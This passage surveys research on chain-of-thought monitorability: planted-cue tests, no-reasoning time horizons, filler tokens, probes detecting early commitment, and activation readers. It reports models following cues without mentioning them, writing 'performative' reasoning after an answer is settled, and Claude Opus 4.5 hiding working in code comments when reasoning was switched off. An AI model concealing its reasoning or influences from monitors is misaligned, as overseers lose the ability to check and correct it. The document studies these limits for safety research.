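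Duzan and Cooper Stickland put the suite's overall scores for frontier reasoning models at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. OpenAI reports that longer reasoning generally raised the scores. Reinforcement learning raised them early on but otherwise had little effect in the two large training runs it examined. OpenAI also trained a series of models that differed a hundredfold in the computation used for their initial training. At the same level of ability, a smaller model that reasoned for longer was usually easier to monitor than a larger one that reasoned briefly. This agrees with the theory, since a larger model can compute more between tokens. But OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and the medium-sized one did not fit the trend.

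Longer reasoning does not help every model either. Gema and colleagues found that higher reasoning effort made OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models less likely to follow a preference without recording the decision, but it did not do so for DeepSeek V4 Pro or a model called Inkling.

In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues found that their original rule for selecting the suite's questions kept every question on which the cue appeared to have a positive effect. If a cue has no effect, about half of the questions can still pass by luck, and the monitor then loses points for failing to find an influence that wasn't there. One test had seemed to show traces becoming less informative late in a reinforcement learning run. When Guan and colleagues used some of the runs to select questions and the rest to score them, too few questions remained to report a result for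 that stage. The apparent decline was therefore noise, but the test also can't show that the traces stayed informative.

Stricter selection can make two models' scores hard to compare, because a cue that sways one model may not sway the other, and the scores then come from different questions. The other two kinds of test depend on correct labels. If a model finds a solution that the experts missed and writes out every step, a process test can still count an omission. If a model honestly solves a programming task that was supposed to be impossible without cheating, the monitor loses points for not reporting any cheating.

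Duzan and Cooper Stickland also found that the results can depend on which influence is used. On the same metric, their casual remarks and position patterns gave scores of 0.16 for everyday choices, 0.49 for ratings, 0.18 for hard exam questions and 0.81 for programming.

A trace could get a perfect score and still be incomplete. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A monitor can fill in that step and still follow the trace. Their metric measures how much a reader can work out from the trace with the help of the reader's own knowledge.

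### Whether an unmentioned cue is a fault

Barez and colleagues call a trace unfaithful if it leaves out a decisive cue. Zaman and Srivastava call it incomplete, and they tried to show that such traces still reflect the model's reasoning. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, finding that at least 80% of the relevant traces did not mention the cue. Then they generated 128 traces for each question and estimated the chance that at least one trace in a group of a given size would mention it. When the cue was a professor's opinion, that chance reached nearly 90% for one model with groups of 16, while it stayed below 50% for the other two. Larger groups made little difference when the cue was in metadata or visual marks. They conclude that the model could have mentioned the cue in many of the traces that left it out.

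That conclusion is stronger than the data support. If each trace had only a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. If the chance for a metadata cue were one in a thousand, 16 traces would raise it to only 1.6%. Different rates of mention alone could therefore explain the different curves. A reader usually has only one trace, so the relevant figure for the professor cue is 13%.

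Their second experiment provides better evidence. They took a trace that the model had written with the cue in the prompt, placed it after the same question without the cue, and measured the probability of the hinted answer. If the trace had merely justified an answer that was already fixed, adding it should not have changed that probability. When the cue was the professor's opinion, adding the traces raised the probability in all three small models, even though the traces did not mention the professor. Results for larger models and other cues were more mixed.

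The cue influenced the answer partly through these traces, perhaps by leading the model to give arguments for the hinted option that it would not otherwise have made. A reader could predict the answer from the traces, but could not tell from them that it might change if the professor favoured a different option.

### Cues that take work to use

Another objection to the low mention rates is that copying an answer from a hint takes almost no computation, so the depth limit would not force the model to write about the hint, though it might for an influence that takes many steps to use.

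Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this in 2025 with Google's Gemini models. Dhoot and Hao repeated the test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (2026). The simple cue gave a wrong answer in a tag. The complex cue gave a rule for working out the wrong answer, such as (X + D) mod 4, where each letter stands for a number, starting with A as 0 and B as 1. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26. Dividing that by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for C.

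With simple hints, every model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint more often than it gave that answer when there was no hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it was never more than about 5 points, and models that followed the hint generally wrote out the calculation. But models also followed complex hints much less often. Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that a model might ignore a complex hint because it can't decode it, or because it is less likely to use a hint that it has to reason about.

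They also measured whether the models needed a trace to decode various rules. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could multiply numbers of several digits without writing, while most of the others could not. But even when models could have used the rule silently, they usually wrote about it, so much of what these traces disclosed was a matter of habit. For every combination of model and rule, less than 30% of followed cues went unmentioned.

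Duzan and Cooper Stickland applied the same idea to their casual remarks. Instead of stating that an airline's parent company had underpaid its staff, the prompt connected the airline to the offence through a chain of companies scattered among other details. Most models needed a trace to follow a chain of six links, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 needed one only when the chain had 15. On everyday choices, the share of reversals the monitor detected rose from 12% to 51%, so it still missed about half.

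One possible reason is that the attitude behind the choice, like the suspicion about the patient, takes few steps to form. A model may have to write down each inference to work out which airline underpaid its staff, but then need only a few layers to count that against the airline.

### What the cue leaves inside the model

When enough answers change, an experiment with a planted cue can show that the cue was a cause and that many traces omitted it, but not what the cue did inside the model. After reading that a professor favours C, a model might become more confident that C is correct, or it might keep its own opinion but choose C to please a user who seems to trust the professor. It might also copy the letter without forming any view about the professor. A log of the model's thoughts would differ in each case, but the answer and the trace could be identical.

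Varying the cue can narrow this down. For instance, if a professor's opinion changed many more answers than a stranger's, that would suggest that the model gives weight to expertise. But this would describe a tendency over many questions, and the model could still have followed the cue to please the user on some of them and because it trusted the professor on others.

The loan decisions raise a further difficulty because their traces contained other reasons. The applicant's religion may have changed how much weight the model gave to the debts, in which case the passage about debt describes a real step but omits its cause. Or the model may have reached a decision first and then produced the argument about debt to fit it, which would make the trace false as well as incomplete. Comparing the two applications shows that religion made a difference, but not which of these happened.

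## Tests with the trace removed: what models can do without writing

Planted cues show that traces omit influences, but only the ones researchers thought to plant. Another approach measures how much a model could leave out. Researchers make the model answer problems immediately, without writing any reasoning, and record which ones it solves. A trace for any of those problems could omit every step and the answer could still be right. If the model solves a problem only when it can write first, the solution depends in some way on the text.

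Developers often provide a setting that turns off a model's separate reasoning stage, but the model may still reason in writing elsewhere. With this setting, Claude Opus 4.5 did almost as well as usual on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. It had a tool for running Python code, and it repeatedly wrote code that contained long comments and printed something trivial. A proper test has to remove such tools and check each answer for written working.

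### The no-reasoning time horizon

Scores on different sets of problems are hard to compare, so researchers convert the results into human working time. METR (2026), an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, uses about 230 tasks, each labelled with the time a person needs for it. A model typically attempts each task eight times. METR fits a curve to the successes and failures to find the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The no-reasoning time horizon is the same measure for direct answers.

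Suppose a model that has to answer at once gets these results:

| Time a person needs | Share of problems the model solves |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 80% |
| 2 minutes | 67% |
| 4 minutes | 50% |
| 8 minutes | 33% |
| 16 minutes | 20% |

The model's no-reasoning time horizon is four minutes, measured by how long the problems take people. The model answers in moments, and it still solves a fifth of the problems that take people 16 minutes. The time horizon doesn't measure serial depth, since a network can do in parallel some of what a person does in sequence.

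Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on fairly easy competition mathematics, and horizons had been doubling every nine months. Claude Opus 4.5, with its reasoning turned on, estimated how long the problems would take a typical entrant in AIME, an American school competition; nobody timed people on them. If all the estimates were double the true times, the horizon would be 1.75 minutes, but the doubling time would stay the same.

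Time horizons have grown faster for models that can reason in writing and use tools. METR estimated in January 2026 that these horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate they more than quadruple in nine months, the time the no-reasoning horizon takes to double. The comparison is rough because METR's tasks are not competition mathematics, but it suggests that through 2025 the longest tasks models could do depended increasingly on writing.

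Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of a LessWrong post, gives a higher estimate of 25 minutes (range 15 to 50) for an internal OpenAI model, and says the horizon would reach an hour in 2027 if the trend holds. Starting from 3.5 minutes in November 2025, a nine-month doubling time would give about nine minutes a year later. Either progress in unwritten reasoning has sped up, OpenAI's unreleased model was well ahead of the public ones, or the two estimates rest on different kinds of task, and we can't tell which from a second-hand figure.

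A model with a horizon of 25 minutes fails half the time at that length, so the horizon doesn't imply that gaps in a trace are usually that long. If the model split a long problem into ten such parts and wrote down only the result of each, it would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. To solve long problems reliably, a model has to take unwritten steps that it almost never gets wrong, or write enough to catch its mistakes.

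### Better prediction and unwritten reasoning

In November 2026, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), which found that lower perplexity in the base model and some changes of architecture make models better at answering without a trace.

A base model is a language model after its first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token of existing text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts, and lower is better. Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Each halving of the probability adds one bit to a token's score, so the four scores are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits. Their average, 1.5, is the log-perplexity. The perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.8, which means that the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally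 likely tokens each time.

It makes sense that prediction and unwritten reasoning would improve together, because written text often skips steps, and learning to predict it gives a model practice at working out those steps without writing them. A textbook might state that a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm has a perimeter of 30 cm, without mentioning the third side. To give 30 a high probability, the model has to find that side and add all three in a single pass.

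OpenAI's base models have recently improved quickly by this measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, and published OpenAI's figures. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code that was kept out of training. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. If the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning holds, direct answers should have improved unusually fast in 2026.

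There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and that scores are hard to compare across model families because they split text into tokens differently. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts this. Mowshowitz also notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, despite being released almost three years apart. If perplexity alone determined how well a model reasons without writing, the two should be about equally good at it.

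*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), the post that Barlark summarizes, finds a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and the ability of the finished models to answer without a trace. According to Barlark, one check measured the perplexity of 25 models with publicly available weights on an alignment team's internal code, documents and Slack messages. Private text is a good choice because the models are unlikely to have seen it in training. The tests of Claude models excluded any model that reasoned in more than 10% of its answers. For the remaining models, they counted any answer that contained reasoning as wrong. Counting those answers as wrong can only lower a model's score, so the estimates are conservative.

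draganover concludes that improvements in perplexity "consistently lead to" better unwritten reasoning. A correlation across models doesn't establish that. Newer models tend to have lower perplexity, but they also tend to be larger and to have had more training of other kinds, any of which could help with direct answers. A cleaner test would compare models that differ only in how long their first stage of training lasted.

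Architecture also affects how well a model reasons without writing, separately from perplexity. Barlark reports in the same post that GPT-6 Astra, which is said to use looping, scored about 6.6 standard deviations above the line fitted to earlier models on one benchmark. It was far better at direct answers than its perplexity would predict, as one would expect of a network that takes more steps per token. A developer that wanted to stop unwritten reasoning from growing would therefore probably have to stop improving perplexity, but that alone would not be enough.

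Pachocki and colleagues say that a model's ability to answer without a trace is an imperfect proxy for how informative its traces are. They still take their results as a sign that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought.

### Combining facts in one pass

A time horizon measures how much work a model can do without writing, but not what that work consists of. Researchers can learn more about the content from questions that require several facts, because they know which intermediate result the model needs. For example, to answer "Which element has an atomic number equal to the number of players in a football team?", the model has to recall that a team has 11 players and then that element 11 is sodium. If it answers "sodium" at once, it has probably represented the number 11 somewhere without writing it. Asking who first isolated that element adds a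 third fact, that Humphry Davy isolated sodium.

A correct answer doesn't prove that the model went through these steps. Davy isolated several elements, so a model that guessed a famous chemist would sometimes be right. The training text might also have contained the two facts side by side. Good tests use combinations of facts that nobody is likely to have written down, and compare the model's score with the score expected from guessing.

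The order of the layers can also prevent a model from combining two facts it can recall separately. If the network finds the number 11 in layer 60 but looks up elements in layer 40, the number arrives too late for the lookup. Writing "11" solves the problem because the next pass can read it from the bottom layer.

A model that suspects a patient is a child would need about as many reasoning steps to adjust the dose as it needs to answer a three-fact question. It has to connect the suspicion with the fact that children need smaller doses, and then with the dose it was about to recommend. The trace might show only the final dose.

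### Filler tokens

Some experiments give the model extra tokens before its answer that contain no reasoning. The researcher adds filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, after the problem, and the model has to answer immediately after the filler. If the model's answers improve, the meaning of the filler can't be the cause.

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports no benefit from filler for the early models GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Some newer models do gain. On a set of relatively easy competition problems, filler raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%, an increase that chance would produce less than once in two million experiments. Repeating the problem many times helped about as much. However, a commenter on Redwood Research's blog tried filler with DeepSeek v3 and found no statistically significant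 gain.

The blog's readers also discussed how meaningless tokens could help. At each filler token, the network can work on part of the problem and store the results for the pass that produces the answer. Filler at the start of the prompt wouldn't help, because the computation at each token can't use later tokens. Repeating the problem has a further advantage, because the network can use the whole problem when it processes the early words a second time.

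Filler tokens let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add serial depth. In the squaring example, 300 filler tokens would not get the 100-layer model past step 100, because none of them carries a result back to the bottom layer. But if the task were to find which of 200 candidates satisfies an equation, the model could in principle test a different candidate at each position. It might also try the same problem in several ways and choose the most common answer, as one of Redwood Research's readers suggested.

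The filler might improve answers only because it changes the prompt. Models are sensitive to such changes, and a long run of numbers might make the model respond as if the question required a correct answer. Repeating the problem gives a similar gain, but this doesn't rule out the explanation, since repetition could have the same effect. Still, experiments with small transformers have shown that extra tokens can help with computation whatever the tokens are, at least when the problem can be split into parallel parts.

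A direct-answer test, in which the model writes nothing before its answer, underestimates how much reasoning a model could leave out of a trace, because the words of a real trace provide the same extra positions as filler does. A model that writes 2,000 tokens about the fares and timetables of two trains has 2,000 positions where it could also be working on something else. A fairer test adds filler of about the same length as the trace.

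### Whether models skip what they could skip

A model that can answer without writing may still reason in writing when it is allowed to. In the experiments with complex hints, models usually wrote about a rule even when they could have applied it without writing about it. Having to answer at once is also unusual for a model, so it may use a different method from the one it uses with a trace.

These tests identify questions for which the architecture doesn't force the model to write down its reasoning, but they don't measure how much traces omit. On those questions, how complete a trace is depends on how training has led the model to write. Finding out whether the model settled on an answer before writing the steps requires measurements inside the network, for example with probes.

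Out of 100 problems, Claude Opus 4.5 solves about 45 directly and 51 with filler. Suppose it solves 90 with a trace, including all 51. For 45 problems, the trace may have contributed nothing. For another six, the model may have needed the extra positions but not the words. Solving the remaining 39 depends on what the trace contains, although the model might need only a few lines of it.

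## Probes: when the answer is settled inside the model

Researchers record a model's activations while it writes about a problem and check at each step whether the activations already contain the final answer. This tests whether the model is still working on the problem as it writes.

### How a probe learns to read an answer

To train a probe, researchers have the model answer many questions. They save activations from each trace and label them with the model's final answer, even when it is wrong, because the probe is meant to predict the model's answer rather than the correct one.

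The simplest probe compares average activations. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave a model yes-or-no questions and recorded its activations at the last token before the trace. They took the average activations for questions the model went on to answer yes and subtracted the average for those it answered no. If each set of activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for yes and (1, 2) for no, the difference would be (2, −1), which points from no towards yes. The probe scores a new question from −1 to 1 by how closely its activations line up with that direction. Activations of (4, 1) score 0.76 and activations of (1, 3) score −0.14, so the model is more likely to answer yes to the first question.

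This works less well in the middle of a long trace, where most tokens don't carry the answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that a probe reading one token at a time predicted only 32% of DeepSeek-R1's answers to four-option questions. An attention probe, which combines all the tokens so far using learned weights, predicted 88%. They trained it on traces cut off at random points, so it can estimate each option's probability at any stage.

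A probe this flexible might combine clues in the activations into an answer the model had not yet reached. Boppana and colleagues therefore also used forced answering, in which they cut off the trace and had the model itself choose an option immediately.

### A 40-sentence trace

Suppose a model writes 40 sentences about the two trains before it recommends the 9:10. After each sentence, a probe estimates the probability that the recommendation will be the 9:10:

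| After sentence | Probability of the 9:10 | What the model has just written |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | Nothing |
| 11 | 0.61 | The 9:10 arrives at 10:25 |
| 12 | 0.93 | The 9:40 arrives at 10:55, five minutes before the meeting |
| 25 | 0.95 | Both trains have a café |
| 34 | 0.97 | The 9:10 is the better choice |
| 40 | 0.99 | The arrival times are correct |

One way to define the point of commitment is the first sentence after which the probability stays above 0.9 until the end. Here that is sentence 12, so 28 of the 40 sentences, or 70%, come after it. The first stated preference appears in sentence 34. A stricter threshold of 0.96 would put the point of commitment somewhere after sentence 25.

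This trace has two separate faults. Sentences 13 to 33 read like a comparison still in progress, although the answer is already settled. The trace also never mentions the model's estimate that the 9:40 might be late, which made a five-minute margin decisive. Stopping the model after sentence 12 would remove the surplus text, but the estimate would still be missing. If the model had stated the estimate in sentence 12 and continued to sentence 40, the trace would include the reason for the answer and mislead only about when the answer was settled. A probe for the final answer can detect surplus text but not a missing reason, because it learns to predict what the model will answer and not why.

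### "Performative" reasoning

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model keeps writing as if it were undecided although its activations already show strong confidence in an answer. They tested DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion weights) and GPT-OSS (120 billion) on questions from MMLU, most of which require only recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of GPQA. They compared the probe and the forced answers with a monitor, a third AI model that read the text so far and named an answer only if the text indicated one.

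On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the probe's and the monitor's rates of improvement over the trace. A value near zero means new text helped both about equally. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond, so that model's reasoning was partly performative even on the hard questions.

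In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. One of these traces answered a question about what the term "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence didn't change.

Some of the hesitation was genuine. Backtracking, sudden realizations and second thoughts appeared in 4.5% of steps in the less confident traces and 2.0% in the confident ones. Still, some expressions of doubt appeared with no sign of doubt in the activations. Boppana and colleagues also looked for a link in time between changes of mind in the text and shifts in the probe's output, but the pattern differed between models and datasets.

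### Five kinds of mismatch

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied nine models with 7 to 32 billion weights on seven sets of reasoning problems. They mainly used the logit lens, which needs no training. It takes activations from a layer partway through the network and applies the network's final step to them, skipping the layers in between, to get a probability for each token. Li and colleagues counted a model as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, and they counted the text as having arrived once the correct answer appeared in it. These two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps. Li and colleagues sorted the disagreements into five overlapping kinds:

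| Kind | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | The signals disagree, and the internal one barely changes during the step | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The internal signal shifts sharply, but the answer stated in the text doesn't change | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | The internal signal disagrees with the text at high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | The signals disagree for several steps and then agree again, with no correction in the text | 5.2% |
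| Premature convergence | The internal signal reaches the answer at least two steps before the text | 1.4% |

Li and colleagues interpret confabulated steps as text the model writes after it has decided. But their definition also covers steps where the answer is already in the text while its internal probability is low and stays low. About 85% of confabulated steps came from traces in which the internal signal was not at least two steps ahead of the text. The 58% is therefore not the share of mismatches that come after a decision. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it misses cases where the model settles early on a wrong one.

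Three of the comparisons paired a Qwen2.5 model with a version that DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning traces from R1. This training had no consistent effect on how often the signals agreed. Agreement hardly changed for the 7-billion-weight model, rose by 5.6 percentage points at 14 billion and fell by 10.6 at 32 billion, where most of the fall came from one set of problems. The mix of mismatches at 32 billion also changed a lot, with confabulated steps falling from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches and contradictory states rising from 7.1% to 28.9%. A monitor designed to detect surplus text would miss many of those contradictions.

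### Deleting, altering and blocking steps

A probe can show that the answer is available early, but not whether the later text affects it. Researchers test this by changing the text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after each sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence in it. They define the commitment boundary as the sentence that raises this confidence most. In mathematics traces from the model gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so answers tended to form in a single sentence. The boundary usually came 13% to 23% of the way through the trace for a Gemma 4 model, and 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b. They left out questions the models could answer correctly without a trace, so the text before the boundary helped produce the answers.

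Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of the numbers before it. With half of the numbers changed, the figures were 72% and 27%. The comparison is somewhat biased against the later text, because the model could still read an intact first part when the later numbers were wrong, but had no later text to fall back on when the earlier numbers were wrong. The later text can still influence the answer, since 28% of answers changed when half of the later numbers did.

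Li and colleagues replaced single steps with text from a different trace. Replacing a confabulated step changed accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, while replacing other steps in the same traces lowered it by about 2. In another test, they cut traces off at a confabulated step and had the model answer. Accuracy was 2.8 points higher than when they cut a step or two away. However, they chose the confabulated step where the correct answer had its highest probability, which favours that result.

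In tests that alter steps, copying can also look like reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave models worked solutions to school mathematics problems, most of which ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Corrupting the last third of the solution lowered the accuracy of a model with 3 billion weights by 76 percentage points, but by only 4 when Garcia first removed the answer line. Small models also tended to repeat a wrong answer line even when all the working above it was correct, though a model with 32 billion weights almost never did. A large drop in accuracy after altering the end of a trace may therefore show only that the model was copying the answer from there.

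Another method leaves the text unchanged but blocks attention from later steps to a chosen sentence. According to Scalena and colleagues, Paul Bogdan and colleagues did this and found that a few sentences had an outsized influence on the answer. This is consistent with answers forming in a single sentence, but an influential sentence may not state the reasons for the decision. In the train example, blocking sentence 12 would probably change the recommendation, although that sentence gives only an arrival time.

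### Whether a readable answer is a decision

Just before a model writes "Paris", its activations have to favour that word, whatever the model concludes later. A probe might therefore be detecting the next word rather than a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with puzzles that have several candidate answers. They took activations from just before the model named a wrong candidate, and trained one probe to predict that name and another to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next name was right 97% of the time, and the probe for the final answer was right 22%, little better than the 19% expected from guessing.

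On MMLU questions, another model, Qwen3-8B, showed the opposite pattern. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 63 percentage points, and the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23. The final-answer probe was already 40 points above baseline before the model had mentioned any option. When the model answered wrongly, this probe's prediction matched the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time, so it was detecting the model's choice. The two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe, and Han and colleagues couldn't establish which difference mattered. Their results rule out the next-word explanation for these MMLU questions, but not for early answers in general.

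In an exploratory test on the puzzles, Han and colleagues replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with activations from just before another's. The model then wrote the other name 70% of the time, but its final answer changed only 0.5% of the time. A model's next words can therefore change without affecting its conclusion.

A probe may also find an answer that the model would not yet give. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes this point about written arithmetic, where the model's own output usually settled on the correct answer only near the end of the trace. The objection is weaker for the MMLU results of Boppana and colleagues, because forced answering, which uses the model's own output, was also accurate early.

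An early answer is also not necessarily final, because the text that follows can still change it. When Cox and colleagues replaced whole traces with an ellipsis, the answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, so the models mostly didn't need the trace. But when the researchers substituted a trace that argued for the wrong answer, all five models changed their answers more than half the time on the task of spotting anachronisms.

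### Whether later text is a check

Text after the point of commitment may still be a check, since checking a correct answer should leave it unchanged. A check that finds a mistake and changes the answer can't come after the point of commitment, because of how that point is defined. Suppose that in sentence 30 the model notices that the 9:10 doesn't run on Sundays and switches to the 9:40. The final answer is now the 9:40, so the point of commitment moves to sentence 30 or later.

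Li and colleagues argue that if confabulated steps were real checks, they would sometimes change the answer. They examined 314 traces containing such steps, and the answer never changed during those steps. But a step counts as confabulated only if the internal signal barely moves, so the definition already excludes most successful checks.

Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which a check worked. On a question about Python, the probe was 90% confident in an answer that would have been right for Python 2. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

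Stopping traces early gives an estimate of how much such checks improve accuracy. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% and used the probe's prediction as the answer. This cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. The skipped text therefore added a net 3% of the correct answers at most, and part of that loss may come from the probe's errors. This is roughly what we would expect if the later text were a check that rarely finds an error. Scalena and colleagues add that later text might also help the model adjust its confidence or prepare for further questions, which a test of the final answer would not show.

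### Decisions whose grounds are missing

To check whether a trace states the grounds for an answer, researchers need to know those grounds. Cox and colleagues therefore supplied the cause themselves. While the model wrote its trace, they added the direction their probe had found to the activations, or subtracted it. This changed the answer more often than adding an equally large vector in an unrelated direction.

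The models then wrote traces that supported the new answer. Cox and colleagues pushed one model towards judging a sentence about sport plausible, and it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. Other traces contained only true statements, but the answer didn't follow from them. A trace with a false premise is unfaithful, and one whose true premises don't support its answer is at least incomplete, because it omits whatever decided the answer. However, the influence was artificial and acted only while the model was writing. The same intervention rarely changed a reasoning model's answers.

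Du and colleagues counted a step as consequential if it changed the probability of the model's original answer by more than 10 percentage points. Only 1.8% of steps did so in mathematics traces from a model with 1.7 billion weights, so a reader of an ordinary trace may not find a sentence where the decision was made.

They also trained AI models to find these steps from the text. Of the steps that the better models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in traces that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 8% to 16% in traces that ended in a correct answer. A reader may therefore be able to find where a solution went wrong, but will have much more trouble finding what made a good solution work.

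A step may be necessary even if it changes nothing on this measure, which shows only where the outcome became more or less likely. For example, a model may need the value of one part of a long logical expression to work out whether the whole expression is true. If the model would write that value down in almost every attempt, writing it doesn't change the probability of the answer.

### Easy and hard questions

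Most of these studies find more surplus text on questions that the model can answer without writing a trace. Cox and colleagues used probes before the trace began to predict how a model would judge anachronisms and social behaviour, and the probes scored at least 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On logical deduction, where writing a trace generally helped the models more, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88. Du and colleagues found that traces on hard competition problems almost always contained at least one consequential step, while traces on easier problems more often had none.

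The benefit Li and colleagues saw from cutting traces off at confabulated steps also depended on the task. It was about 8 percentage points on logical deduction and tracking shuffled objects, but disappeared on competition mathematics and GPQA-Diamond. On those harder tasks, the steps that seemed unnecessary may have helped the model reach its answer.

How easy people find a question is a poor guide to how early a model settles on its answer, though. Garcia found that models settled early in fewer than 5% of cases on school mathematics, probably because even simple arithmetic can take several dependent steps. Scalena and colleagues found that the position of the commitment boundary depended more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task.

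In contrast, Li and colleagues found that the internal signal and the text tended to agree less on tasks where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy more, with a correlation of −0.42. But without one set of planning problems, the correlation was +0.09.

The same question can also go from hard to easy as models improve. Boppana and colleagues ran their MMLU test on smaller models trained on R1's traces. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mainly in the second half of the trace. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the probe could predict most answers almost as soon as the model began to write.

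## Trained activation readers: attitudes the trace left out

A probe can detect only what someone trained it to detect. An activation reader is more flexible because it is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in ordinary language. If a model recommends the 9:10 train because of an estimate of delays that it didn't write down, a good activation reader could report that estimate. But nobody has a collection of activations labelled with the attitudes they contain, so researchers have had to find other ways to train these readers.

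### Readers trained on questions with known answers

One way is to give the assistant an instruction that determines the right answer in advance. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) used conversations in which the assistant was instructed to behave in a certain way, such as acting like a pirate. They recorded the activations and trained a second model, the reader, to answer questions about them, for example about the assistant's tone. In some examples the reader receives activations only from the conversation that follows the instruction, so it can't simply read the instruction back.

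*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added two more kinds of training data. The researchers turned seven existing collections of labelled text into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review is positive. They also trained the reader to predict up to 20 tokens from just before or after the point where the activations were recorded. This second task needs no labels, and it made up about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples.

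The reader's prompt contains a placeholder for each activation vector from the other model. At an early layer, the software scales the vector to the length of the reader's own activation at the placeholder and adds the two. Suppose the reader's activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the other model's is (0, 20). The software shrinks the second to (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9).

The main tests used models with secrets. Twenty of these models played Taboo, a game of giving hints about a word such as "moon" without saying it. The word was stored in the model's weights and did not appear in the prompt, so a reader couldn't find it by reconstructing the text. The oracle, which had never been trained on activations from a model with a secret, named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

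Karvonen and colleagues also taught models invented facts about 100 fictional people and then gave them only a person's name. When asked about that person's favourite food or sport, the oracles for openly available models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without the training. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. Readers can therefore recover some information that appears nowhere in the text, but they are often wrong. These oracles also usually answer even when they have little evidence, because nobody trained them to express uncertainty.

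### Training a reader without known answers

A reader that answers questions depends on someone asking the right one, and the question itself can suggest an answer. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a reader that needs no questions, the natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the rebuilding error:

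loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original vector, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding entries. At each step, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write the descriptions that give the smallest error, while ordinary training brings the reconstructor's output closer to the original vectors.

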